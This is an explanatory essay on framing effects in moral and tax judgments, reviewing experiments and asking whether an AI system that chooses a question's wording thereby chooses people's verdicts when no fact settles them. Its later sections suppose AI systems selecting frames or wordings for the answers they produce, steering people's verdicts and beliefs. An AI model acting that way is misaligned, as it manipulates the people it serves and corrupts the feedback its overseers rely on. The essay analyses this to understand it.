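# AI manipulation where moral verdicts depend on framing and no fact settles them

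## What does it mean for a moral verdict to depend on its framing?

Framing is the way someone words a question, orders the options, emphasises some features over others, and sets the starting point for counting gains and losses. People often answer differently when only the framing changes. In the best-known demonstration, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second offered a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people chose the first. Another group read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. Most of this group chose the second.

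When a moral verdict depends on framing, whoever words the question has some influence over the answer. Kahneman and Tversky, in *Choices, Values, and Frames* (1984), pointed out that a physician or a presidential adviser could sway a decision this way without distorting or suppressing any information. AI systems are now in a similar position, because they choose the words when they summarise options, give advice, and put questions to people whose answers shape how later systems behave. If there is a right answer, or at least the person has a settled opinion, one can compare the outcome with it and tell whether the wording led the person astray. It is harder to tell when neither seems to exist.

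### Frames and verdicts

A *frame* is the wording, order, emphasis or reference point someone uses to ask a question. Two frames are *equivalent* when they describe the same facts and options. A *verdict* is the moral judgment a person gives in a particular frame, and a *framing effect* is a difference in people's answers between equivalent frames.

This sense is narrower than the original. Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 definition, quoted in *Framing* (Grüne-Yanoff, 2016), covers the decision maker's whole conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies. That conception depends partly on the person's own norms and habits, whereas the narrower sense covers only the part that somebody else can control.

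In *(A, f)*, the economists Salant and Rubinstein (2008) write *c(A, f)* for the option a person chooses from a set of options *A* in frame *f*. Standard choice theory omits *f* because it assumes the frame makes no difference. A framing effect occurs when *c(A, f)* and *c(A, g)* differ although *f* and *g* are equivalent. Salant and Rubinstein also define the set of all options that the person would choose from *A* in at least one frame. An observer who knows that frames matter, but cannot see which frame applied, can learn only that set. The notation does not specify whether any member of the set is what the person really wants.

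Equivalent framings are harder to write than they seem, because ordinary wording often conveys information relevant to the merits of the options. Salant and Rubinstein warn that such information is not a frame. Grüne-Yanoff describes an experiment by Sher and McKenzie in which participants poured half the water from a full glass into an empty one and then had to move "the half-empty glass". Most moved the glass that had started full. The phrase "half-empty" conveyed information about the glass's history, even though both glasses now held the same amount. The disease problem has a similar weakness, because its certain option is described only by the number saved or only by the number who die. Grüne-Yanoff reports that the effect disappeared when researchers stated both numbers. People may have taken the incomplete description as a hint about what to choose, which would be reasonable.

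So a convincing example needs two wordings that provably describe the same quantity. The economist Thomas Schelling found such an example in the tax code.

### Schelling's child-tax example

*Helping the Poor Is Not Intuitive*, from Bleeding Heart Libertarians, recounts a discussion Schelling led with his students at Harvard's Kennedy School. He told them that families get a tax reduction for each child and asked whether the reduction should be larger for the rich than for the poor. They said no. He then pointed out that the law could instead treat a family with children as the normal case and impose a surcharge on the childless. He asked whether the childless poor should pay as large a surcharge as the childless rich, and they again said no.

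Some invented figures show what went wrong. Suppose there are two income levels and the law produces these four bills:

| | Poor household (income $30,000) | Rich household (income $200,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Tax without a child | $3,000 | $50,000 |
| Tax with one child | $2,000 | $49,000 |
| Gap | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A legislator can write this law in two ways. In the reduction frame, the statute lists the first row and subtracts $1,000 for having a child. In the surcharge frame, it lists the second row and adds $1,000 for not having one. Each household pays the same amount under either version, and "reduction" and "surcharge" both refer to the difference in the last row.

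The gap is *g(poor)* at the low income and *g(rich)* at the high one. The first "no" means the rich should not get the larger reduction, so *g(rich)* ≤ *g(poor)*. The second "no" means the poor should pay a smaller surcharge, so *g(poor)* < *g(rich)*. No pair of numbers satisfies both conditions. If the legislator follows the second answer and sets the surcharge at $500 for the poor and $2,500 for the rich, a poor childless family pays $2,500 and a rich one pays $51,500. The same law also gives a rich family $2,500 off for having a child and a poor family $500, which the students had rejected a few minutes earlier.

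In the notation above, let *A* contain two kinds of tax law, one in which the gap is larger for the rich and one in which it is not. The students choose the larger gap for the rich in the surcharge frame but reject it in the reduction frame.

Two possible defenses of the students fall short. The first is that they want the rich to pay more and the poor less. That wish is consistent, but it concerns the level of the bills. Adding $5,000 to both of the rich household's bills would satisfy it and leave the gap unchanged. The second is that each "no" means only "not necessarily", so both kinds of law are acceptable. This would remove the contradiction, but it doesn't fit what people do when they have to name an amount.

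Kuehnhanss and Heyndels (2018), in *All's fair in taxation*, surveyed local politicians in Flanders, 608 of whom gave usable answers. One group said how much more a couple with a first child should receive each month than a childless couple, and the other said how much less the childless couple should receive. Both wordings describe the same difference. According to FREE Policy Briefs' *When Fair Isn't Fair*, the average premium for having a child fell with income under the first wording, from €330 for a couple on €2,000 a month to €132 for a couple on €6,000, and rose under the second, from €178 to €368.

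Different politicians answered the two versions, so no individual there contradicted himself. In *Framing and Taxation*, McCaffery and Baron (2003) had the same 49 people judge both versions, with identical final bills. On average, participants thought the bonuses too generous to the rich and the surcharges too hard on the poor. In the version about children with one earner in the family, 19 people switched sides in the way Schelling's story predicts, one switched the other way, and 29 did neither. McCaffery and Baron also note that an earlier questionnaire among 219 employees of German firms had not found the effect. The contradiction is therefore common but not universal, and one has to find out whether a particular person's verdict depends on the frame.

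American law at the time did favour the rich on this point, because a deduction saves more tax at a higher rate. By McCaffery and Baron's figures, the deduction of about $3,000 per child was worth $450 to a family in a 15% bracket and $900 to one in a 30% bracket.

### Three readings of the contradiction

On one reading, a student who gives both answers has a *latent preference*, a stable view that frames distort. Each answer then measures that preference with error, some from the frame and some from noise. Economists often build models this way. Salant and Siegel's *Contracts with Framing*, for instance, uses one function for how buyers value a product in each frame and another for their true willingness to pay without framing. The second function determines what buyers do once the framing wears off, when those who overpaid return the goods. In Schelling's case, it is less clear what would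 correspond to returning the goods.

Much AI training relies on the same picture. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and developers train the first model to score well on those predictions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method assumes each rater has a preference, the task captures it, and averaging over raters recovers the signal.

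Their doubts about the first two lead to another reading, in which people *construct* the preference on the spot. The student had no view about tax gaps until Schelling asked. The question brought some considerations to mind, and the student built an answer from them. McCaffery and Baron explain their own results in roughly this way. People hold several attractive principles, such as avoiding penalties, helping children and expecting the rich to pay more, and they apply whichever one the wording makes most salient. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw the implication for AI that asking people what they want influences what they come to want.

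Ghafouri and colleagues give an example from an existing dataset of harm ratings. One rater scored a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls at 100 out of 100 for harmfulness, and scored a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. The researchers class this as a constructed preference. The rater could instead have misread a technical sentence, although the researchers report that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks.

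On the remaining reading, the preference is *indeterminate*. A preference or verdict is *frame-indeterminate* when it varies with the frame and no fact makes one frame's answer the person's real one. Indeterminacy is a stronger claim than construction, which concerns how an answer comes about. A constructed answer could still have some authority, for example if the student would construct the same one every time after thinking it through. An indeterminate answer has no such authority. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) takes a related position on choices between options whose values resist comparison. It argues that preference data cannot reveal what the person values in these cases because there is no preference to reveal.

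Schelling's student might well fit more than one reading. The student's wish that the rich should bear more of the total burden would probably stay the same however the question was worded, but the student may have no view about the gap.

All three readings predict that *c(A, f)* will vary with *f*, so the pattern of answers alone cannot decide between them. Better evidence comes from what people do once they have seen both frames. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, 46% of respondents would buy a second $10 theatre ticket after losing the first, while 88% would buy a ticket after losing a $10 note. When the same people saw both versions, the lost-note version made them more willing to replace a lost ticket, but the lost-ticket version did not change their willingness to buy a ticket after losing a note. One frame seems to have corrected the other, as we would expect if people had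 a latent preference, or at least regarded one construction as better. In the disease problem, however, people who saw their conflicting answers were puzzled, and after rereading they still wanted the safe option in one version, the gamble in the other, and consistency as well.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman later wrote of Schelling's example, a case of the second sort, that "there is no underlying preference that is masked or distorted by the frame". He extended the claim to the disease problem and to a choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, and added that "our moral intuitions are about descriptions, not about substance".

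Kahneman's claim is stronger than the experiments alone support. *Framing Effects and Mikhail's Linguistic Analogy*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, illustrates this with order effects, in which people judge a moral dilemma differently depending on which other dilemma came first. There is evidence that the first dilemma draws attention to part of the causal structure of the second. If so, people are responding to substance, but to different parts of it at different times. Something similar could be true of taxes, since "surcharge" draws attention to a real burden on the childless poor. But noticing a real feature in each frame does not tell the student how much weight to give it, so it still seems possible that Kahneman's claim is true of the tax gap, if not of framing in general.

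### Two senses of "no fact"

Kahneman's claim is about what a person prefers. The claim that there is no right answer about the tax is separate, and either can be true without the other.

Suppose there is a correct answer about how large the gap should be, perhaps because one arrangement does most for children's welfare. The student may still have no determinate view on it, just as someone may have no opinion about a sum they have never worked out. Suppose instead that morality leaves the matter open and several arrangements are equally defensible. A different student may still want equal gaps, say so in every frame, and vote accordingly. This student has a definite preference even though no fact settles which of those arrangements is right.

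The philosopher Regina Rini, quoted in the same lecture notes, makes a third, related claim. She argues from framing effects that moral judgments respond to idiosyncratic factors that people cannot reliably detect and set aside. This is a reason to distrust the judgments as evidence, but it leaves open whether there is a moral fact.

The distinction matters because AI systems learn different things from people's answers. Some aim to serve a particular person. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) criticises the standard view that such a system is aligned with a person when it acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible. If the person has no determinate preference about some matter, the system has no preference to satisfy, even if there is a right thing to do, and more data would not help. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* grants that a system could in principle learn to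 replicate human responses to hard choices. Similarly, a system could learn *c(A, f)* for every frame and predict the student's answers perfectly, but it would still have to pick a frame before it could act on one of those answers.

Other systems use people's verdicts to learn what is right or harmful in general, as when developers train a content filter on thousands of harm ratings. A single rater's lack of a settled view is less serious here, because the ratings serve as evidence, and if there is a fact about harmfulness, better questions and more careful raters may get closer to it. The absence of any such fact would undermine the project, because the filter would have nothing to be accurate about and could only reproduce the wording its developers happened to use. Training systems on norms for their social role instead of on preferences may not avoid the problem. *AI Agents and Hard Choices*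 objects that such norms can also conflict in ways that resist comparison.

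## How far does framing move moral judgments, and does reflection remove it?

Framing moves moral judgments modestly on average, but much more in a few famous problems. The broadest evidence is *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021), which pooled 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. In each experiment, one frame described the options by their good outcomes, such as lives saved, and the other by their bad outcomes, such as lives lost. The researchers included only experiments in which both frames had the same expected value and participants made a moral judgment, which excluded studies of people choosing their own medical treatment.

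### The size of the effect

In most of these experiments, a different group saw each frame. The groups' answers differed by 0.50 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). For a choice between two options, a standard conversion puts this at roughly 61% of one group and 39% of the other choosing the same option. The effect was much larger in the best-known example, Kahneman and Tversky's original disease experiment, where the figures were 72% and 22%, or about 1.2 standard deviations on the same scale.

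The effect also varies a lot between experiments. The researchers estimate that about 80% of the variation in results comes from real differences rather than sampling error, and that the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.3. Some frames therefore probably have no effect, and others twice the average.

The published average is probably too high. Small studies tended to report larger effects than big ones, and unusually many results fell just past the threshold for statistical significance. Both patterns suggest that weak results went unpublished. When McDonald and colleagues added 93 hypothetical missing results to balance the published ones, the average fell to 0.22, or about 55% against 45%. This correction assumes that the missing results mirror the published ones, so it is only a rough estimate.

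The evidence is also narrower than the number of studies suggests. Of the 243 effects that the researchers sorted by scenario, 207 came from the disease problem or a modified version of it. We know much less about framing in other moral questions. Still, the basic finding looks secure. In *Priming Effects Are Fake, but Framing Effects Are Real*, Knobe (2025) contrasts research on framing, which has held up, with the once-popular claim that a dirty desk or a hot drink can change people's moral judgments, which has repeatedly failed to replicate.

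Comparing groups that see different frames doesn't show how many individuals would change their verdict if the frame changed. Suppose 25% of people would move towards an option in the second frame and 15% would move away from it. The groups would differ by only ten percentage points, even though the frame changes the verdicts of 40% of people. McDonald and colleagues criticise an earlier meta-analysis for overlooking this when it concluded that about 80% of moral intuitions stay the same when the frame changes. Researchers have to question each person more than once to count how many change their verdict.

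### How often people change their answers anyway

People sometimes give different answers to a moral question when nothing relevant has changed. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of their two studies, the patients differed, for example, in how many years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs appeared in every session. The analysis covered 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second.

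When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, individuals repeated their answer about 99% of the time. On controversial pairs, people departed from their usual choice around 10–18% of the time across the two studies, and 12–14% in the larger one. Only five of the 52 participants in that study made the same choice every time on all six pairs. Someone who departs from their usual choice 13% of the time will give different answers to the same pair on two occasions about 23% of the time (2 × 0.13 × 0.87).

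Some of this could be framing, because the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their features. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, offers a cleaner measure. He gave 241 people the same six dilemmas in the same order three times, about a week apart, and changed only the characters' names. In each dilemma, someone could save several people by causing one death. On average, 14% of participants switched sides of the rating scale between the first and second rounds, and 12% between the second and third. About 6% reversed their verdict on a surgeon killing a patient for his organs, compared with 16–20% for diverting poisonous gas towards one worker to save five.

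The corrected average framing effect, at ten percentage points, is slightly smaller than the share of people who reverse themselves from one week to the next. In an experiment with two groups, such random wavering should not produce a framing effect, because it affects both groups and should not push their averages apart. It matters more when researchers count people who contradict themselves, since some would have done so without any change of frame. The direction of the contradictions helps distinguish the two, because noise should send people both ways in similar numbers, whereas a framing effect should send most of them the same way.

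### Tax verdicts outside Schelling's classroom

By this test, the contradiction in Schelling's tax example is more than noise. Among the people who switched sides in McCaffery and Baron's study, 19 switched in the predicted direction and 1 in the other when the question was about one-earner families with children. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided in the predicted direction would occur about twice in 100,000 times. The split was 13 to 1 for two-earner families with children. It was weaker for questions about marriage bonuses and surcharges, at 10 to 3 for one-earner couples and 13 to 5 for two-earner couples.

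Changing only the unit has a similar effect. *The Political Psychology of Redistribution* (McCaffery and Baron, 2005) describes an experiment in which people named a fair tax for households at several incomes, sometimes in dollars and sometimes as a percentage. For an income of $25,000, the two methods produced almost the same tax, a little over 9%. For $200,000, the average was 16.8% when people answered in dollars and 24.6% when they answered in percentages, a difference of $15,600. Some of this gap may be arithmetic error. But McCaffery and Baron also point out that there is no agreed benchmark for the right amount of redistribution, so they can show that people are inconsistent but not which answer is wrong.

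The Flemish politicians surveyed by Kuehnhanss and Heyndels took part in their municipalities' budget decisions, yet their answers also depended on the frame. According to FREE Policy Briefs, the researchers invited 5,928 politicians. The 608 who gave usable answers were about a tenth of those invited and may not represent the rest.

Some evidence also comes from real decisions. Portuguese municipalities choose what share of local income tax revenue to withhold, up to 5%. A reform changed the rate that applies when a municipality fails to report its choice from 5% to zero. Municipalities could still choose any rate in that range, so standard economic theory predicts no change in what they chose. *On Defaults, Framing, and Local Tax Policy* (Bruns and Lopes da Fonseca, 2023) found that the reform did change their choices. However, a default differs from a change of wording, since politicians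 might have taken the new default as a recommendation.

### Do training and reflection help?

If frames distort a stable view, people who have thought hard about a problem should resist them better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tested this in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* with 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Each participant judged problems modelled on the disease problem and on the "trolley problem", which asks whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five from a runaway vehicle.

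The philosophers were no better than the other academics at resisting framing. In the disease-type problems, 79% of the philosophers chose the gamble when the options mentioned deaths and 32% did when the options mentioned lives saved, compared with 83% and 43% of the other academics. The philosophers' gap was slightly larger, but not significantly so.

The order in which people judged the cases also mattered. In one version of the trolley problem, a bystander diverts the vehicle onto a track where it will kill one person, and in another the bystander pushes someone in front of it. Across all participants, 24% rated the two acts as equally good or bad when they judged the diversion first, compared with 45% when they judged it second. Philosophers were no less susceptible to such order effects, even those who said they had expertise in the problem or already had a stable opinion about it.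 These subgroups were fairly small, so the study could have missed a modest reduction in their susceptibility.

Half of the participants were told to reflect on arguments for both sides and on other ways of describing the case, and they had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the other participants and were less likely to rate the two trolley acts as equivalent (39% against 54%), but the framing and order effects were no smaller. This surprised Schwitzgebel and Cushman, who still suspect that some people are expert enough to resist these effects.

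Horvath and Wiegmann (2021) report slightly more encouraging results in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They tested expert moral philosophers and laypeople on five kinds of framing. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark away from five swimmers towards a fisherman, and the question mentions either the five people he would save or the one he would kill. This wording significantly affected laypeople but not philosophers. The disease problem affected both groups and produced the largest effect of the five. The average effect across all the scenarios was smaller among philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the discussion below their post, Wiegmann acknowledged that the shark result would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

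Philosophical training therefore offers little protection against framing, at least in these tests. It is less clear whether reflection does, because the participants thought about an imaginary case for a minute or two, without discussing it with anyone or returning to it later. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends philosophers' use of such cases and argues that expertise with them depends on how one considers them. If so, a quick online survey may not draw on that expertise at all.

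### Error or indeterminacy?

McDonald and colleagues treat framing effects as evidence of error. If a person gives contrary verdicts under two equivalent frames, the verdicts cannot both be correct, so whatever produced them is unreliable. This argument assumes there is a correct moral verdict. Even if there is one, it does not show whether the person has a real preference that one of the frames concealed.

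The three readings of Schelling's example lead us to expect somewhat different things from further testing.

| | Latent preference | Constructed preference | Frame-indeterminate preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question in one frame | Some wavering, mostly where the preference is weak | The same answer as long as the same considerations come to mind | Possibly no wavering at all |
| Confidence | Lower where a frame can reverse the answer | High when one consideration dominates | Possibly high in both frames |
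| Seeing one's own contradiction | One answer gives way | The person works out a new answer | Both pulls persist, or the choice between them is arbitrary |

The results on repeated testing mostly fit the view that people have latent preferences. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gave to each feature of a patient, and then how close each decision was. In the controversial cases, people wavered more when the two patients scored similarly by their own weights (the correlation between stability and the difference in scores was 0.43). They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. Someone with a real but weak preference would behave this way. The evidence is not decisive, because the weights came partly from the same answers, and someone with no determinate preference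 might also waver most when the considerations are evenly balanced.

There is less evidence about confidence. The philosophers who reported a stable opinion were as susceptible to order effects as the others, which suggests that people are poor judges of whether their opinions are stable. But a person can hold a firm view and still misjudge how well it will withstand a misleading question.

Knobe describes noticing the contradiction in his own reaction to the disease problem. He has three intuitions at once: the safe option is correct in one frame, the gamble is correct in the other, and the correct answer cannot differ between them. On his account, framing effects need not involve unstable judgments, because each intuition may be stable but inconsistent with the others. This seems to match the last column of the table, and it would explain why training and reflection reduce framing effects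 so little.

Knobe's own comparison with visual illusions gives defenders of latent preferences a good reply. Two lines of equal length can still look unequal after we measure them. This reflects how our vision works and gives us no reason to doubt that the lines have a length. *Framing Effects*, another set of lecture notes on moral psychology, makes a similar comparison with distance. People judge an object to be nearer when someone else in the scene could reach it, but nobody concludes that the object has no definite distance. The notes conclude that there isn't enough evidence to settle Kahneman's claim that no preference lies beneath the frames.

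The defender can also point out that moral views are usually stable. People repeat their verdicts on easy kidney cases almost without exception, and in Rehren's study, ratings of even the difficult dilemmas correlated at about 0.7 from one week to the next. If people have definite preferences about most cases, their preferences in hard cases are probably weak rather than absent, and a frame can easily mask a weak preference. Horvath, replying to a sceptical commenter, made the related point that we can be wrong about our own moral commitments, so a bias could hide them from us.

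These are good reasons to reject the general claim that people have no moral preferences, but they are weaker when applied to a particular verdict that reverses with the frame. We can check a judgment of length or distance with a ruler. The nearest equivalent for a preference is probably what the person would conclude after long reflection and then stand by even when that meant giving something up, which none of these studies measured.

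More answers of the same kind could not fill the gap either. Suppose a person has a latent preference, positive if it favours the safe option and negative if it favours the gamble. Each frame adds a push, and the person chooses according to the total, with some noise. Say we work out from hundreds of trials that the total is +3 when the outcomes are described as lives saved and −1 when they are described as deaths. The person might have a preference of +1, with pushes of +2 and −2; a preference of −1, with pushes of +4 and 0; or no preference, with pushes of +3 and −1. All three predict exactly the same answers. To choose between them, we would need to know how hard each frame pushes, which requires knowing what the person would say without a push. Someone who thinks the preference is indeterminate can accept the totals but deny that they divide into a preference and a push.

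Rehren found a pattern that is ambiguous in the same way. People who reversed their verdict between the first and second rounds had much higher odds of reversing it again in the third, and those who scored higher on open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse. Both findings count against the idea that people were changing their minds for good reasons. But a double reversal could come from someone who makes a mistake and then returns to their real view, or from someone who has no view and keeps switching.

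A longer experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could randomly assign people to different starting frames, let them read, argue and reconsider for several months, and then record their verdicts. If people have latent preferences, the starting frame should gradually stop mattering. If it still predicted their verdicts after they had seen every argument, the case for indeterminacy would be much stronger, although a defender of latent preferences could still say that the starting frame's effect had not worn off. For now, indeterminacy seems most plausible for questions like the tax gap, where two attractive principles conflict and most people have never had to rank them. It seems least plausible for the easy kidney cases, where people agree with one another and answer consistently.

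## If no fact settles the verdict, does the choice of framing settle it?

Suppose a person's verdict on the tax gap is frame-indeterminate, and an AI system is about to ask for it. It may seem that the system gets to decide the answer:

1. The person's verdict varies with the frame.
2. No fact favours one frame's answer over the other's.
3. Anyone who asks the question must use some frame.
4. The system picks the frame.
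5. So the system picks the verdict.

Without premise 2, the other premises would still show that the system influences what the person says. But if the person had a latent preference, a bad frame would only lead them to misreport it, and somebody could in principle correct the mistake. If the person has no such preference, their answer can't be a mistaken report of one.

Premise 2 covers both senses of "no fact". If the person has no determinate preference but there is a right answer about the tax, the system still picks the verdict, and critics can ask whether it picked the right one. If there is no right answer either, critics have nothing to check the system's choice against.

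### From contingent to manipulable

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made a broader version of this argument in a LessWrong post, "Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable". He thinks most people hold weak versions of several values, and that circumstances determine which one they apply to a new question. Their values therefore depend on facts that could have been different, such as which question came first, and an agent that can change those facts can change their values.

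Armstrong argues that designers can't avoid this by having the system ignore contingent influences, because people's values are underdetermined without them and a system meant to maximise those values would have no basis for choosing what to do. Someone has to decide which influences count. For example, he answers the question of whether people's drunken behaviour reveals their true values by asking whether you want it to. Deciding to accommodate drunk values is itself a choice, which people will probably make while sober.

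But an agent can manipulate a contingent verdict only if it controls a fact the verdict depends on and can foresee that fact's effect. A person's verdict may instead depend on their upbringing, which nobody can now change, or on a chance remark whose effect nobody could have predicted. Armstrong assumes a "sufficiently powerful and intelligent agent", but framing requires much less power. Any system that asks a question controls the wording, and it may have records of how thousands of people responded to each version.

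### The journalist survey

Armstrong's main example is an old survey in which interviewers asked Americans two questions. One was whether communist journalists should be free to report from the USA, and the other was whether American journalists should be free to report from the USSR. By his figures, the share who said yes depended on the order:

| | Communist journalists first | American journalists first |
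|---|---|---|
| Yes to communist journalists | 36% | 73% |
| Yes to American journalists | 66% | 90% |

Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, cite Hyman and Sheatsley's original 1950 report. They date the experiment to 1948 and give the lower figure for communist journalists as 37%, not 36%, but agree on the higher figure of 73%.

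Different people answered in each order, so the survey doesn't show whose verdict would have changed, but it does limit how many such people there could have been. Imagine 100 people, each with an answer they would give in each order. With the American question first, 73 would say yes to communist journalists. With it second, only 36 would, so at least 37 people would say yes only when the American question came first. There can be at most 64 such people, because only 64 would say no when it came second. If the 36% figure is replaced with 37%, the range becomes 36 to 63. Both ranges assume that the two groups were alike, and they ignore sampling error.

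The two extremes describe very different populations:

| Answer about communist journalists | Fewest changeable people | Most changeable people |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in both orders | 36 | 9 |
| Yes only when the American question comes first | 37 | 64 |
| Yes only when the communist question comes first | 0 | 27 |
| No in both orders | 27 | 0 |

Suppose a system knows how each person would respond and can choose the order for each. In the left-hand column, it could get at most 73 people to say yes, the same number as if it asked everyone the American question first. In the right-hand column, it could get all 100. Knowing how each person would respond therefore raises the total only if the same order pushes some people towards yes and others towards no.

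Even in the left-hand column, the system gains control over *who* says yes. It could hold the total at 50 by moving any 14 it chose of the 37 people whose answers can change. Suppose a ten-person committee has four members who always say yes, two who always say no, and four whose answer depends on the order. The system could produce either eight yes votes or six no votes, then do the opposite in another committee, and someone who looked only at the overall total might not notice.

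Some evidence suggests that the same frame can push different people in opposite directions. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) examined a survey that asked about confidence in major companies either before or after questions about feeling powerless or left out. Among people in the middle of this alienation scale, 10% had a great deal of confidence in companies when the alienation questions came first, compared with 33% when they came afterwards. Among the least alienated, the figures were 52% and 40%, but that difference rests on only 108 people and could be due to chance.

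Smith also analysed a later repetition of the journalist experiment by the survey researchers Schuman and Presser. Among people who would admit communist reporters, almost all supported access for American ones whichever question came first. Among those who would not, 22% supported access for Americans when the communist question came first and 40% when it came second. (These figures follow Smith's text. His table has the column headings the other way round.) A system that knew someone's attitude to communist reporters could therefore predict whether the order mattered to them, but only roughly, because the order also affected answers about communist reporters. About 57% would admit them when that question came first and 76% when it came second, so between 19% and 43% of people would admit them only if asked about them second.

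### Some verdicts are out of reach

A system that picks the frame can get only the verdicts in Salant and Rubinstein's set, which contains the options the person would choose in at least one frame. For some people, "no" may be the only option in that set.

These limits can be uneven, as two questions about abortion show. Stark and colleagues asked people in 14 samples from 12 countries whether abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children, and whether it should be legal when the baby has a strong chance of a serious defect. When the question about a defect came first, support for abortion in the married woman's case was 3 to 21 percentage points lower in every sample except Japan's. Support in the case of a defect never differed by more than 3.5 points between the two orders.

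The system therefore chooses only among the verdicts a person can be brought to, and often it just makes one of them more likely. But if a question has two possible answers and the person could be brought to either, the system still has plenty of control. The verdicts a person can be brought to may also change over time. Armstrong suggests that a contingent value can become very strong when somebody attacks it, until it forms part of the person's identity. If so, a verdict that once depended on framing might later hold in every frame, though none of these surveys followed people long enough to find out.

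### Using a frame and selecting it for its result

Everyone who asks a question uses a frame, but most people don't choose it for the answer it will produce. In a passage that Grüne-Yanoff quotes, Kahneman and Tversky distinguish accidental framing effects from those that somebody deliberately exploits. An interviewer who happens to ask about communist journalists first affects the verdict, but it would be odd to say that the interviewer picked the verdict.

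One way to tell whether a system picks the verdict by choosing the frame is to ask whether it would have used a different frame if this one had led to the other verdict. A system that searches for a frame *f* in which *c(A, f)* is "yes" would have switched, but one that always lists options alphabetically would have kept the same frame. Unless the system's choice of frame depends on the expected answer in this way, it doesn't follow from premise 4 that the system *picks* the verdict.

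It makes no difference whether anyone intends this. If a developer tried many wordings and kept whichever earned the most approval, the resulting system would select frames by the verdicts they produce, even if nobody had set out to influence those verdicts. Even if designers chose alphabetical order innocently, keeping it becomes a decision once they learn that it produces 73% agreement and the reverse order 36%, although they may have good reasons to keep it. If they tossed a coin to choose the order instead, nobody would select the verdict, but the toss would still determine it.

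According to Grüne-Yanoff, a policymaker may reframe a choice either to help people choose what they really want or to get them to choose what the policymaker prefers. If a preference is frame-indeterminate, there is nothing the person really wants on the matter, so even a well-meaning AI system cannot justify reframing as helping the person choose it. The system would need another justification, such as the person's welfare or a claim about what is right.

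### Information carried by the frame

People may also have good reason to respond to a frame, as the experiment with the half-empty glass suggested. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore propose a stricter kind of equivalence. Two descriptions are *information equivalent* if the listener can learn nothing relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Responding differently to two descriptions suggests irrationality only if they are equivalent in this sense.

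Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects and Rationality*, give a simple proof that a speaker's choice of frame can be evidence about a relevant fact. Suppose a speaker choosing between frames *A* and *B* is more likely to use *A* when the fact, *C*, is true than when it is false. By Bayes' rule, *C* is then more probable if the speaker uses *A* than if the speaker uses *B*.

A doctor can say either that 80% of patients survive a treatment or that 20% die. Suppose half of all treatments are better than usual, and the doctor mentions survival for 80% of those and for 40% of the rest. A patient who hears about survival should put the probability that the treatment is better than usual at two-thirds (0.4 ÷ 0.6). A patient who hears about deaths should put it at a quarter (0.1 ÷ 0.4). The first patient can therefore reasonably be keener on the treatment.

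Experiments suggest that people make inferences of this kind. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) had participants read either that girls do just as well as boys at maths or that boys do just as well as girls. The first wording treats boys as the standard, and people who read it were more likely to say that boys are naturally better. The researchers also tested how well participants could infer a journalist's beliefs from similar sentences about two fictional groups. In the first experiment, those who favoured the group treated as the standard scored 80%, and the others scored 70%. So the people who seemed to be swayed by the wording were, on average, slightly better at recognising what it implied.

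If a verdict changes because the second frame conveyed something new, the person has responded to evidence, and the change should not count toward premise 1. But the inference is sound only while the speaker's choice of frame tracks the relevant fact. A system that mentions survival whenever it wants the patient to accept treatment does not meet this condition. Its wording is then no evidence that the treatment is better than usual, so the probability should stay at one half, but a patient who follows the normally sensible habit of trusting the wording will wrongly put it at two-thirds.

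Information does not explain every case either. Sher and McKenzie think the evidence for this explanation is strong when a frame describes a single proportion, such as a survival rate, but less clear for choices between a safe option and a gamble, like the disease problem. In Schelling's example, the students knew that the same law could be written either way, so they probably could not have learned anything from the word "surcharge" about how large the gap should be.

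### Frames that bring out real reasons

A frame can also draw attention to a consideration that matters. For this reason, the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that it can be rational to value the same option differently under different frames. One of his examples is Agamemnon, who can see the sacrifice of his daughter both as murder and as obedience to a goddess. Both descriptions are accurate, and each emphasizes something the other doesn't.

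Grüne-Yanoff describes a related account by Gold and List, in which a frame affects the order in which people consider the relevant propositions. In the disease problem, someone may be disposed to accept both that it isn't worth risking that nobody is saved and that it is unacceptable to condemn some people to certain death. If the outcomes are described as lives saved, the person considers the first proposition and chooses the safe option before reaching the second. If they are described as deaths, the person starts with the second and chooses the gamble. The propositions the person accepts within each frame are therefore consistent, even though their dispositions conflict.

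Stark and colleagues attribute the effect to the norm of evenhandedness, the idea that rival parties should get the same treatment. The norm should change answers only if people accept it, favour one party, and don't think of it until the second question. In the journalist survey, people who had just demanded access for American journalists seem to have realised that fairness required the same for communist ones.

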